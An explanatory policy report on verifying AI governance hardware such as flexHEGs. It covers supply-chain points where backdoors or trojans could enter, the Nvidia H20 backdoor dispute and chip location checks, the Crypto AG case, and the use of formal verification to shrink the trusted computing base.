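# How rival parties can check that AI governance hardware has no backdoors and works as specified

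## The devices, the two assurances, and where a hidden function can enter

AI governance hardware is equipment on or beside an AI chip that reports or limits how the owner uses the chip. Chips are an attractive place for such controls because training a leading AI model takes very large numbers of them, their supply chain runs through a few companies, and they can't be copied the way data or code can. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys several proposed mechanisms. Some would record how much computation went into a model. Others would confirm a chip's location or its connections to other chips, or stop a chip that has no valid licence.

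Within one country, a regulator can back up such a device with courts and inspectors. Rival states have fewer such options, and they seldom agree on a third party that both would let into their data centres. Such hardware, known generally as a governance device, could take the third party's place if both rivals trusted it. Each would need confidence that the devices in its own data centres do nothing hidden and that those in its rival's data centres work as specified.

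### How a flexHEG works

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a governance device proposed for this setting. David "davidad" Dalrymple, an AI alignment researcher, originated the concept. In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues published a first design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They described the components and reported work on a demonstration unit costing under $5,000, which they did not expect to fully meet their security requirements. A three-part report followed in April 2025 for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder.

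The design centres on the guarantee processor, a small computer between the AI chip and everything outside it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, listed what it might observe: the AI chip's memory, the instructions sent to the chip, its traffic with other chips, its built-in performance counters and its power consumption. Power readings are hard to fake without physically changing the hardware, but a sophisticated owner could forge memory readings that travel through several other components. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour an "interlock", a component placed on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor can then work without relying on the chip's internal workings.

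A secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor to stop the owner from altering the processor, feeding it false readings or extracting its secret keys. The enclosure may be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves signs an inspector can find, or tamper-responsive, so that the device erases its keys or disables the chip when it senses interference. Tamper evidence is enough to verify past use, but guaranteeing future use also requires tamper response.

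This process produces a signed statement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how devices could build one from "receipts". Suppose three devices contribute 2, 3 and 4 million billion billion operations to one model. Each passes on a signed receipt for its share. The devices add these up to get 9 million billion billion, then produce a coarser claim that the model took fewer than 10 million billion billion operations. Only the coarser claim leaves the data centre. A more general statement might certify that a given set of devices was used in compliance with a given set of rules up to a given date, and reveal nothing else.

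Chips that exchange results can count the same operations twice. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with the running total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that total to its own count, it records 5,000 operations when only 3,000 took place. To prevent this, they propose that each chip keep a log with a separate entry for every chip, and store the highest figure it has received for each entry. For a million chips, the log would take up about 30 megabytes. Data from outside the cluster also needs to be explained, since an owner could pass off the results of an earlier, unreported run as ordinary training data.

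### The two assurances

Suppose states A and B agree not to train models above a certain size without giving notice. State A runs the governed chips, meaning the AI chips whose use the devices report on or limit. State B relies on the statements those devices sign. A is the prover, the party that claims to comply, and B is the verifier, the party that wants evidence.

The guarantee processor inside A's data centres can read A's model weights and training data, so a hidden function could pass them to B. In some configurations the processor can also stop the chips, and a hidden function could do so whenever B chose. Petrie and Aarne add a less noticeable possibility, sabotage by small, unpredictable errors that hold back A's research, which they compare with the Stuxnet operation. A therefore wants no-backdoor assurance, meaning justified confidence that a device in its own facility does nothing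 hidden.

B worries that A's devices, which B does not possess, might omit part of the work from their totals, or that A might have copied a signing key and be producing statements on another computer. A valid signature shows which key signed a statement, but not whether the work was counted correctly. B therefore wants correct-function assurance, which is justified confidence that a device in another party's facility works as specified.

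Both concerns appear among the 25 design requirements that Petrie and Aarne set for a flexHEG. Requirement 11 rules out backdoors for surveillance or control, which is A's concern. Requirement 12 rules out intentional security flaws that would let insiders bypass the guarantees, which is B's concern. Requirement 13 is that third parties can verify the system's integrity. Both states depend on this requirement, because without it each would have to trust whoever made the device.

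In *flexHEG*, a talk given in February 2025, Dalrymple (2025) divided the same ground into three standard properties from information security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read the owner's data, and integrity means that nobody can interfere with it. He argued that the owner must be able to trust the device on both, whatever firmware it later receives. Availability means that nobody can stop the owner from running a computation. Here he gave the governing authority a claim too, since it must be able to block certain computations even if the owner has covert help from a foreign government. The owner must still be able to trust that only openly disclosed policies will ever block anything, and that nobody has a secret way to shut down its operations. Availability is therefore the property on which both A and B have a claim, and the one for which it is hardest to distinguish a governance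 function from a backdoor.

The same two demands apply to devices well away from the chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose equipment for the network links at the edge of a data centre in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They require that the prover cannot hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and that the verifier cannot use the equipment to extract the prover's proprietary information.

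Satisfying one party can make it harder to satisfy the other. An enclosure that reassures B by destroying the device's keys when opened also prevents A from looking inside a working device. Encryption that stops A from forging messages between devices also stops A from reading them, so the messages might contain information A would not have allowed out.

A controls the building, which gives it some protection even if it does not understand the device. The flexHEG designers want the devices to work with no connection to the outside world, or with a one-way link that only lets data in. Petrie and colleagues argued in 2024 that the owner should review whatever the device sends. A spying function achieves little if it cannot send anything out. Isolation is a weaker defence against sabotage because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, a timer could trigger it without an outside signal. Some signed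 statements also have to leave the building, because B relies on them.

In a reciprocal agreement, B would run governed chips too, and A would rely on the reports from those chips. Each state would then need both assurances, possibly about devices with the same design.

### Backdoors, trojans and accidental flaws

A backdoor is a deliberate hidden function or weakness that lets someone observe, control or bypass a device. It can be in a written standard, in circuitry or in firmware, the code that runs a device at its lowest level. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made during design or manufacture. Some trojans act as backdoors, while others make the chip fail or give wrong results. An accidental flaw may give someone as much access to the device as a backdoor would.

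A backdoor is a deliberate flaw, but inspecting a circuit does not reveal whether a flaw is deliberate. Anyone who plans to deny responsibility therefore has good reason to plant a weakness that looks like an ordinary error. Petrie and Aarne expect companies that cheat on domestic rules to look for firmware vulnerabilities because these offer plausible deniability if discovered. A small change to circuitry can likewise pass for a manufacturing defect.

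Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American cryptographic standards, the DES cipher and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Both designs were public, but that did not end the suspicion. Aarne and Petrie think weaknesses in physical defences might be even harder to spot, because designing such defences is a less established science than cryptography. A maker's denial doesn't settle much either, as Nvidia found when Chinese authorities questioned it about backdoors in its chips.

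Whether a weakness is accidental or planted hardly matters for A's security, since B can exploit a mistake it knows about just as well as a backdoor. The distinction matters a good deal for A's response, because A would repair a mistake but make an accusation over a backdoor.

It can also be hard to say whether a function is "hidden". A flexHEG chip with operating licences stops working when its licence expires, and whether that amounts to a kill switch depends on what the parties agreed and disclosed. It would help if the device could refuse any future update that added a backdoor, but Petrie and colleagues judged this probably infeasible for early versions. Someone would first have to define "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home" in a formal language rich enough to express useful rules and simple enough to reason about, and then write an unchangeable layer of firmware that applied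 the definitions without error.

### A flaw in every device or in a few

The number of devices containing a hidden change determines what the change can be used for and how an inspector might find it. According to Aarne and Petrie, the number of compromised devices needed depends on the aim. Extracting a powerful model from the governed system may take only one. Breaking rules on fine-tuning or deployment takes a few, and more for larger violations. Evading limits on large-scale training takes a great many. The same reasoning applies to A's fears. A single compromised device might be enough to steal a model, but shutting down A's whole AI industry would require a hidden function in most of its devices.

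Random inspection works against hidden changes that affect a moderate number of devices. If inspectors examine a fraction *p* of all devices, and *n* devices carry a hidden change, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In Aarne and Petrie's example, inspectors sample one device in a thousand and 1,000 devices are compromised, which gives a chance of 63 per cent. With ten compromised devices, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise the change whenever they examine an affected device, which is optimistic for the subtlest changes.

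When every device has the change, any sample will contain it, but inspectors still have to recognize it. They compare sampled chips with a reference design, which is the agreed layout or a known-good chip. If someone planted the weakness in the reference design itself, every chip will match it. Checking the hardware therefore requires both scrutiny of the design, to catch a flaw in all devices, and control over the chips and their movements, to guard against a flaw in only a few.

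If both states use the same design, a universal flaw also exposes the state that planted it, because the rival can exploit the flaw in that state's data centres after discovering it. Altering only selected devices avoids that risk, but the state must then get those devices to the intended customers. Aarne and Petrie propose making this harder by giving each customer a random assortment of devices, so that nobody can predictably buy up a doctored batch.

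### Where a change could enter

The *specification* comes first, and whoever helps to write it can influence every device. In an international project, the writers would include the states under verification. Petrie and Aarne see this as a significant problem because a state might argue for an enclosure that is vulnerable to one particular attack, or for an interlock with an electrical weakness that only it knows about. Such a flaw could let A falsify its reports or give B a way into A's devices. The proposed defence is to make every participant justify each design choice to experts from the other side, so that a choice with no good engineering reason stands out.

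Most chip designers buy some of their circuits as finished *circuit blocks*, such as a memory controller or an encryption unit, often without seeing how these work inside. A supplier, or a state with influence over one, could hide a function in a block and reach every chip that contains it, even if the chip's designer acted in good faith. Because the supplier may not know where its block will end up, tampering at this stage suits broad surveillance or disruption better than falsifying one state's reports. If a block's design is open-source, both states can read it before they adopt it. Aarne and Petrie name two such designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points.

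*Design software* turns a written description of the chip's logic into a layout of many millions of shapes, too many for a person to read through. Someone who controlled the software, either as its vendor or as an intruder in the design team's network, could alter the layout without changing the description. Every chip made from that layout would carry the change, which would benefit the vendor's home state, or A if A hosted the design team. Engineers can look for such changes by checking that the finished layout is logically equivalent to the description, preferably with tools from a different supplier.

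A factory then makes *masks*, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and uses them in *fabrication*. An altered mask affects every chip printed with it, but staff who alter a processing step can limit the change to certain wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made in batches. The state that hosts the factory would most obviously benefit, either by gaining access to a rival's devices or by obtaining devices for itself that only appear compliant. Changes to dopants, the impurities that set how silicon conducts, are especially hard to detect because they can leave the visible wiring as designed.

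The guarantee processor can share a die (a single piece of silicon) with the AI chip or sit on a separate chip. If they share a die, nobody can divert AI chips before the processor is added, but auditors have to examine part of a large proprietary chip. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues preferred a separate chip because outsiders could audit it more easily, but conceded that someone might intercept AI chips in transit and obtain unrestricted ones. Pairing each AI chip cryptographically with one guarantee processor would reduce that risk.

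In *packaging*, an assembly plant mounts the die in its housing and connects it to the external contacts. A worker or an intermediary could put a different die inside a genuine-looking package. For a retrofitted flexHEG, assembly also includes joining the guarantee processor to the AI chip and closing the enclosure, often at another site. Substitution is best suited to altering a small number of devices meant for chosen recipients. A would want the altered devices for its own data halls, and B would want them delivered to A.

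Ilhan and colleagues' 2026 survey of methods for verifying chip design and fabrication covers dopant changes, die substitution and malicious third-party blocks. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the survey found that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary, and none of these changes can be repaired in software once the chips are in use.

*Key loading* gives each device the secret key it signs with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND report that describes one arrangement, in which the manufacturer fuses keys onto the chip. Anyone who copies a key at that moment can later sign false statements without touching the device, so the device would still pass any physical inspection. A copied key mainly helps A. The damage may be limited to one device or extend to every device whose keys went through the same facility. A related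 trick is to register a public key that belongs to no genuine device. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table of device keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables.

*Firmware* is easier to change and repair than circuitry. Anyone who writes it or holds the key that authorises it can affect every device that loads it, or prepare a special version for a few. The closest everyday parallel is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped modify cars to pass tests they should have failed. Malicious firmware could similarly make a guarantee processor count correctly during an inspection and wrongly afterwards. Most flexHEG designs have the device check a signature at start-up and refuse unsigned firmware, though an attacker with physical access can sometimes disrupt that check. If the source code is public, A can compile the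 firmware itself and compare the result with what it received. B can ask for attestation, a statement signed by the device that gives its identity and the software it has loaded.

*Updates* raise the firmware question again for as long as the device is in service. FlexHEG devices would accept an update only if *k* of *n* named parties had signed it. If B and its allies can supply *k* signatures without A, they can lawfully change what A's devices do. If A's signature is required, A can block the repair of a flaw that benefits it. Anyone who stole enough signing keys could authorize updates without the parties' consent. A rule that chips stop working without a fresh update, say every three months, would increase B's confidence, but it would also give the signatories a disclosed way to shut down A's chips by refusing to sign. Petrie and colleagues concluded that the best way to respect the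 owner's autonomy was probably to use the devices only for verification, with no forced updates.

*Repair* gives A, the party in physical possession, a recurring opportunity to cheat. Large clusters break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions. A technician who opens racks every day could swap a governed chip for an altered one, or report a chip as scrapped and run it elsewhere. Each repair affects one or a few devices, but the total grows over the years. Foreign maintenance staff or suppliers of spare parts could use repairs against A in the same way. The usual safeguards are seals, cameras and strict accounting for failed parts.

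The table sets each stage beside the kind of check that could bring a change to light.

| Stage | Who could make the change | Devices affected | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | States and experts who draft the design | All | Justification of each choice before rival experts; mathematical proof where the design allows it |
| Bought-in circuit blocks | Supplier of the block | All that contain the block | Review of the block's source design; use of open designs |
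| Design software | Software vendor, or an intruder in the design network | All made from the layout | Comparison of the finished layout with the written description, using separate tools |
| Masks and fabrication | Mask maker, factory staff or host state | All from one mask set, or chosen wafers | Imaging of random samples against the reference design; electrical tests by a party other than the maker |
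| Packaging and assembly | Assembly plant or shipper | Usually some | Tests after assembly; X-ray and opening of random samples; tamper-evident shipping |
| Key loading | Staff at the loading facility | One device, or all that passed through | Witnessed key generation; comparison of separately kept key tables |
| Firmware | Authors and holders of signing keys | All, or chosen devices | Rebuilding from public source code; attestation |
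| Updates | A sufficient group of signatories, or thieves of their keys | All, or chosen devices | Publication and review before signing; comparison of the versions that devices report |
| Repair | Owner's technicians or parts suppliers | A few at a time | Inspection of seals; camera records; accounting for failed and replaced parts |

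## Why a maker's word is not enough: the dispute over Nvidia's chips

Since mid-2025 Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has faced opposite complaints from China and the United States. Chinese officials suspected that someone in the United States could locate its chips or switch them off, while American lawmakers complained that nobody could tell where the chips had gone. Nvidia's assurances satisfied neither government. Its chips are ordinary commercial products that no rivals have agreed to use as governance devices, but makers of governance hardware would face the same problem of what they can say or show to a government that does not trust them.

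### From a location bill to a required tool

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Smugglers responded by moving chips through shell companies in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for checks on where exported chips end up. The bill did not specify how makers should track the chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It also did not require a kill switch, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). However, a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the bill left open the possibility of one later.

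Nvidia designed a less powerful chip, the H20, to sell in China under the export rules. The US government restricted H20 sales too in April 2025, then agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. In early August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also argued against the American proposals for built-in controls.

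By December 2025 Nvidia was privately demonstrating software that could estimate a chip's location. TRT World reported that the software timed messages between the chip and servers run by Nvidia. Nvidia announced the wider product as an opt-in service for monitoring the health of a data centre's chips, and repeated that the chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

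On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to show US export officials which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would also check customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties for customers who do not comply.

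The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By 4 December 2026, it was close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

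The bill might not add anything to the chips themselves. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which counts software, firmware, hardware and physical measures as "chip security mechanisms". The Commerce Department could choose to require only periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived. The committee's version also gives the department a year to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill.

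### The evidence on each side

TRT World (2025) quoted the Chinese regulator as giving three grounds: serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already "mature".

The regulator did not describe the security problems. The lawmakers' proposal was real, but it concerned what future chips should do, and if anything suggested that Congress thought existing chips lacked the function. The experts discussed what was technically possible. The regulator's statement cited no test of an H20, no suspicious network traffic and no piece of code. The proposal and the experts' remarks were reasons to examine the chip, but they fell well short of showing that it contained a backdoor.

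Nvidia's reply had a similar gap. Reber wrote that companies should secure products through internal testing and "independent validation", but he named no outside body that had examined the H20 and offered no design or firmware for inspection. His post denied that Nvidia's chips had backdoors and argued that backdoors are bad policy. That argument is a reason for Nvidia not to install one, but neither it nor a sincere denial could rule out that a supplier, an employee or a government agency had installed one without the company's knowledge.

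The wording of the denial also left room for doubt. Nvidia said that its chips had no tracking hardware, but Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reported that the company acknowledged it could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its messages. Both statements can be true, because anyone who exchanges messages with a networked device can time its replies. The denial therefore gave buyers worried about being located less reassurance than it seemed to.

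One good demonstration could have proved the accusation. The H20 was on sale in China, so the regulator's engineers could have run one on an isolated network, recorded everything it sent, and published any unexplained transmission. Finding a command that shut the chip down from outside would have been even more convincing. With published instructions, other laboratories could have repeated either test on their own chips.

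No comparable demonstration could have cleared Nvidia, because a hidden function could, for example, run on a timer and stay inactive throughout the test. Documents from the company would still have required trusting the company. To provide stronger evidence, Nvidia would have had to let outside engineers inspect its design, its firmware and a sample of its chips. That would have exposed valuable trade secrets. It would also have shown a rival government any accidental flaws that Nvidia had not yet fixed, and Washington would have had its own reasons to forbid that.

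Fleet Intelligence is more open than the chips, but only partly. The source code of its "agent", the program that runs on the customer's servers, is public, and its licence lets anyone change and reuse it. Nvidia (2026) describes the agent as read-only, with an offline mode that writes its data to local files. A customer can therefore compile it and inspect what it collects before sending anything. But an unofficial copy of Nvidia's installation guide lists a required component with "proprietary" in its name, so some of the data-gathering code may be closed.

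The chip's signed report about its own firmware, a form of attestation, goes to another service that Nvidia runs. According to a technical post by Nvidia, this service compares the report with reference values that Nvidia produced and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia does not explain in the post how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. A suspicious owner can inspect most of the agent but not the chip underneath it, and an American official who relies on a "pass" is trusting Nvidia's keys, reference values and servers.

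The US government had a separate reason to doubt Nvidia's word. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that the diversion happened several sales down the chain. If he is right, his earlier assurance was wrong because Nvidia could not see that far down the chain, but it would still have misled a government that relied on it.

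Lawmakers also heard conflicting claims about whether tracking was possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review, notes that they put nothing in writing. Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, so this too rests on one party's word. However, the company's decision three weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence supports the claim that tracking is feasible.

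### Disclosed controls and hidden ones

Much of the argument over the H20 failed to distinguish disclosed controls from hidden ones. With a disclosed control, the buyer knows before purchase that it exists, what it does and who operates it, and can refuse it, demand a lower price or plan around it. A hidden control takes away that choice, and its discovery casts doubt on everything else the maker has said. China's regulator was asking about hidden controls, whereas Fleet Intelligence is a disclosed one, even for the customers who must now use it.

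Nvidia opposes both kinds when they are built into the chip. Reber's main argument is that a remote shutdown function creates a single point of failure. Anyone who steals the means of operating it, or finds a flaw in it, can disable chips in hospitals, air-traffic systems and data centres at once, and the owner cannot remove the function because it is in the hardware. He also argued that foreign customers would stop trusting American technology. He accepted optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature, and Nvidia first placed Fleet Intelligence in this category.

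Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The government kept copies of the keys so that it could listen in with legal authority. It disclosed this control, so Clipper supports Reber's claim that disclosure alone does not make a built-in control safe or acceptable. Clipper's best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories demonstrated in 1994, let users forge the data field that identified their key, and so keep the strong encryption while escaping the surveillance. Clipper therefore failed on correct-function assurance, and because its cipher was secret, users also had little reason to believe it had no backdoors.

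Supporters of location checks argue that they need much less than Clipper did. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key that identifies the chip and sends it back, and the server measures the time taken. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds must have come from within 150 × *t* kilometres. If a server in Singapore gets its reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds.

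A slow reply does not prove that a chip is far away, since congestion can delay a message from a nearby one. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China. A smuggler could defeat the check by copying the chip's key to a computer near the server, so the check depends on how well the chip protects the key.

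In this exchange, the server does not need to read the owner's data or be able to stop the chip. Researchers have demonstrated the exchange on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, according to the publication Transformer. James Petrie, whose flexHEG designs the previous section described, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the processors already contain the necessary key.

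Reber's objections are strong against a remote shutdown function and fairly weak against a signed reply to a timing message. A harder objection to answer is that a tracking requirement would lead to more intrusive controls, as some policy experts quoted by Export Compliance Daily feared. The history of Fleet Intelligence gives them some support, since Nvidia described the software as opt-in in December 2025 and it became compulsory for some customers within a year. An owner also has to trust that the firmware answering the timing message does nothing else. Even if the method is harmless in principle, a particular implementation may not be, and the owner would need an inspection of that implementation to find out.

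### Crypto AG

Governments have good reason to take the possibility of a hidden control seriously. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, which used them for diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 Greg Miller of the *Washington Post*, working with the German broadcaster ZDF, reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. He drew on the CIA's internal history of the operation. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

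The machines did encrypt messages, so a customer who tried one would have found nothing wrong. But American codebreakers had weakened the underlying mathematics so that they could decrypt in seconds messages that might otherwise have taken months. The company made at least two versions, a secure one for friendly governments and a weakened one for everyone else, so a customer could have learned little from the good reputation of a neighbour's machine.

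Most of Crypto AG's staff did not know that its machines were rigged. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He sincerely denied that the machines were rigged. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they suspected it had ties to the West. They were right, and their refusal protected them, but they had no way to tell Crypto AG from an honest Swiss firm, which they would have refused needlessly.

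The case shows that a state can own a respected supplier for decades, that the supplier's product can work normally in everyday use, and that honest employees can give false assurances, though it is not evidence about the H20. A Chinese official who had read Miller's report could reasonably have remained unconvinced by Nvidia's denial.

### Why agreements need evidence that both sides can check

In the earlier example of states A and B, A has to accept the device in its data centres before the device can report anything. If A cannot examine the device, the safest course is to refuse it, as Moscow and Beijing refused the Swiss cipher machines. B may take the refusal as a sign that A has something to hide. Nvidia drew a similar inference about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre operator under investigation over suspected smuggling to China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges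 Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports Huang's testimony that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some inspections of shipments were blocked, though it had found no proof of smuggling.

If A does install the device, B can rely on its reports only as far as B is confident that A could not fake them. Let *c* be the chance, in B's judgement, that A is cheating, and *q* the chance that a cheating A could still produce a clean report. If an honest A always produces a clean report, then after seeing one B should put the chance of cheating at *cq* / (*cq* + 1 − *c*). Suppose B starts at 20 per cent. If B thinks A could certainly fake the report, *q* is 1 and the figure stays at 20 per cent, so B has learned nothing from the report. If B has checked the device and puts *q* at 5 per cent, the figure falls to about 1.2 per cent. The device, the report and A's burden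 of complying are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what B was able to check.

Unexplained faults can also make an honest party look like a cheat. Suppose B thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A is cheating. The device raises an alarm in 60 per cent of cases where A is cheating and, because of breakdowns and errors, in 10 per cent of cases where A is honest. About three-quarters of all alarms will then be false. If B can examine the device and its records, it can separate most of the faults from the violations. If it can't, it must either ignore alarms and miss real cheating, or accuse A over what is probably a fault. A, knowing it was innocent, might well conclude that B wanted an excuse to leave the agreement.

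For these reasons the assurance has to be legible, meaning that an outside party can check the evidence for it without taking the maker's or owner's word. B's own experts, or experts B has chosen, must be able to carry out the checks that matter and notice a wrong result, but A need not publish its secrets. A must also be able to check the device for whatever worries A. An independent laboratory helps only if the state relying on it believes it is independent, which is hard when the laboratory, the chip's designer and the factory are all in countries allied with the other side.

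Accusations can also serve trade policy. China's regulator summoned Nvidia in the same month that the company said it would resume H20 sales, while Beijing was trying to build up its own chip industry. A security warning discourages Chinese firms from buying American chips without a formal ban. No public evidence establishes that this was the regulator's motive, and a sincere fear of backdoors would have led to the same summons. Beijing has since objected to such use of security claims itself. ABC Color's *China se opone a politizar la tecnología tras comparecencia de Huang* (2026) reported that, the day after Huang's hearing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said his government opposed "politicising" and exaggerating security in trade and technology.

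A government risks little by making an accusation it cannot support about a closed chip, because the maker cannot disprove it. If both sides could examine the design and test samples, others could ask the accuser to identify the circuit or code and let them inspect it. A government could still decline to buy foreign chips for economic reasons, but it would be harder to present that choice as a response to a backdoor. The maker could no longer dismiss a well-founded accusation as protectionism.

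## Making the trusted part small, open and provable

Letting both states examine a device helps only if the examination could reveal a hidden function. Ordinary testing rarely can, because engineers try only some of the possible inputs and compare the outputs with the correct answers. Someone who plants a backdoor can avoid detection by making it respond only to an input that nobody is likely to try.

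### The limits of testing

Suppose a circuit works correctly until it receives one particular 64-bit number, then sends out a secret key. Testing all 2^64 possible numbers (about 18 billion billion) at a billion per second would take about 585 years, so a year of testing would have only a 1 in 585 chance of finding the trigger.

An inspector with a million copies of the device could divide up the work and finish in about five hours. But the attacker can choose a longer trigger, and each extra bit doubles the number of values to try. For a 128-bit trigger, the same million devices would need about 10 million billion years. A circuit that recognises a trigger that long takes only a few hundred gates, the elementary logic circuits that make up a chip. The trigger could also be a date or a long sequence of events, which tests of single inputs would miss.

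A design with a backdoor can therefore have excellent test statistics. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 tests run every night on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and cover over 90 per cent of the design. Coverage is the share of the design's source lines and listed functions that the tests exercise. A line that compares every input with a secret number runs in every test, so it can count as covered even if the comparison never succeeds. High coverage is good evidence that engineers have caught most accidental bugs, but someone planting a backdoor would design it to pass the tests.

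Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input at once. Testing a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers on every possible pair would require 2^128 tests. But the circuit consists of 64 similar stages that each add two bits and a carry from the stage before, so each stage has only eight possible inputs. If every stage gives the right result for all eight and passes its carry on correctly, the circuit must add every pair correctly. If someone had added a backdoor triggered by a particular input, the proof would fail, and the software searching for a proof could often report that input.

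The verification company LUBIS EDA gives a larger example in an article for RISC-V International, which maintains an open standard for processors. Trying every state in that example would take about 3,000 times the age of the universe, but a formal proof can sometimes cover all the states in minutes. LUBIS EDA, which sells this kind of work, concedes that a full processor is hard for both engineers and their software to verify. Proofs generally get harder as designs grow, so it helps to rely on as little hardware as possible.

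### Shrinking the trusted part

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must all behave correctly for a security claim to hold. If a report about an AI chip depends on the chip's own circuits, the trusted computing base includes tens of billions of transistors in a design that the maker keeps secret. A flexHEG relies as far as possible on the guarantee processor instead. Petrie and Aarne argue that this processor can be smaller and simpler because it doesn't need to be as fast, and that its maker could publish the design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets.

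Caliptra, an open-source security block that designers can build into larger chips, gives an idea of the trusted part's size. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post (Bryankel, 2025), puts the complete block at 1,640,145 gates, which means several million transistors. About 62 per cent of the logic is encryption hardware and circuits that store and move keys.

A guarantee processor might have to be much larger. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power. A processor that only adds up signed receipts could be much smaller, but it would verify less of the AI chip's behaviour. Designers therefore have to choose between checking more of the chip's behaviour and making the processor easy for outsiders to inspect.

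The trusted software needs to be small too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, and that researchers have found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. An operating system for a governance device could leave out graphics, most drivers and much else.

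Researchers have formally verified software of this kind before. In 2009 they published seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof that its code matches its specification. Dalrymple also cites HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as a demonstration that software can be free of exploitable bugs. He expects that adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them would still take a lot of work.

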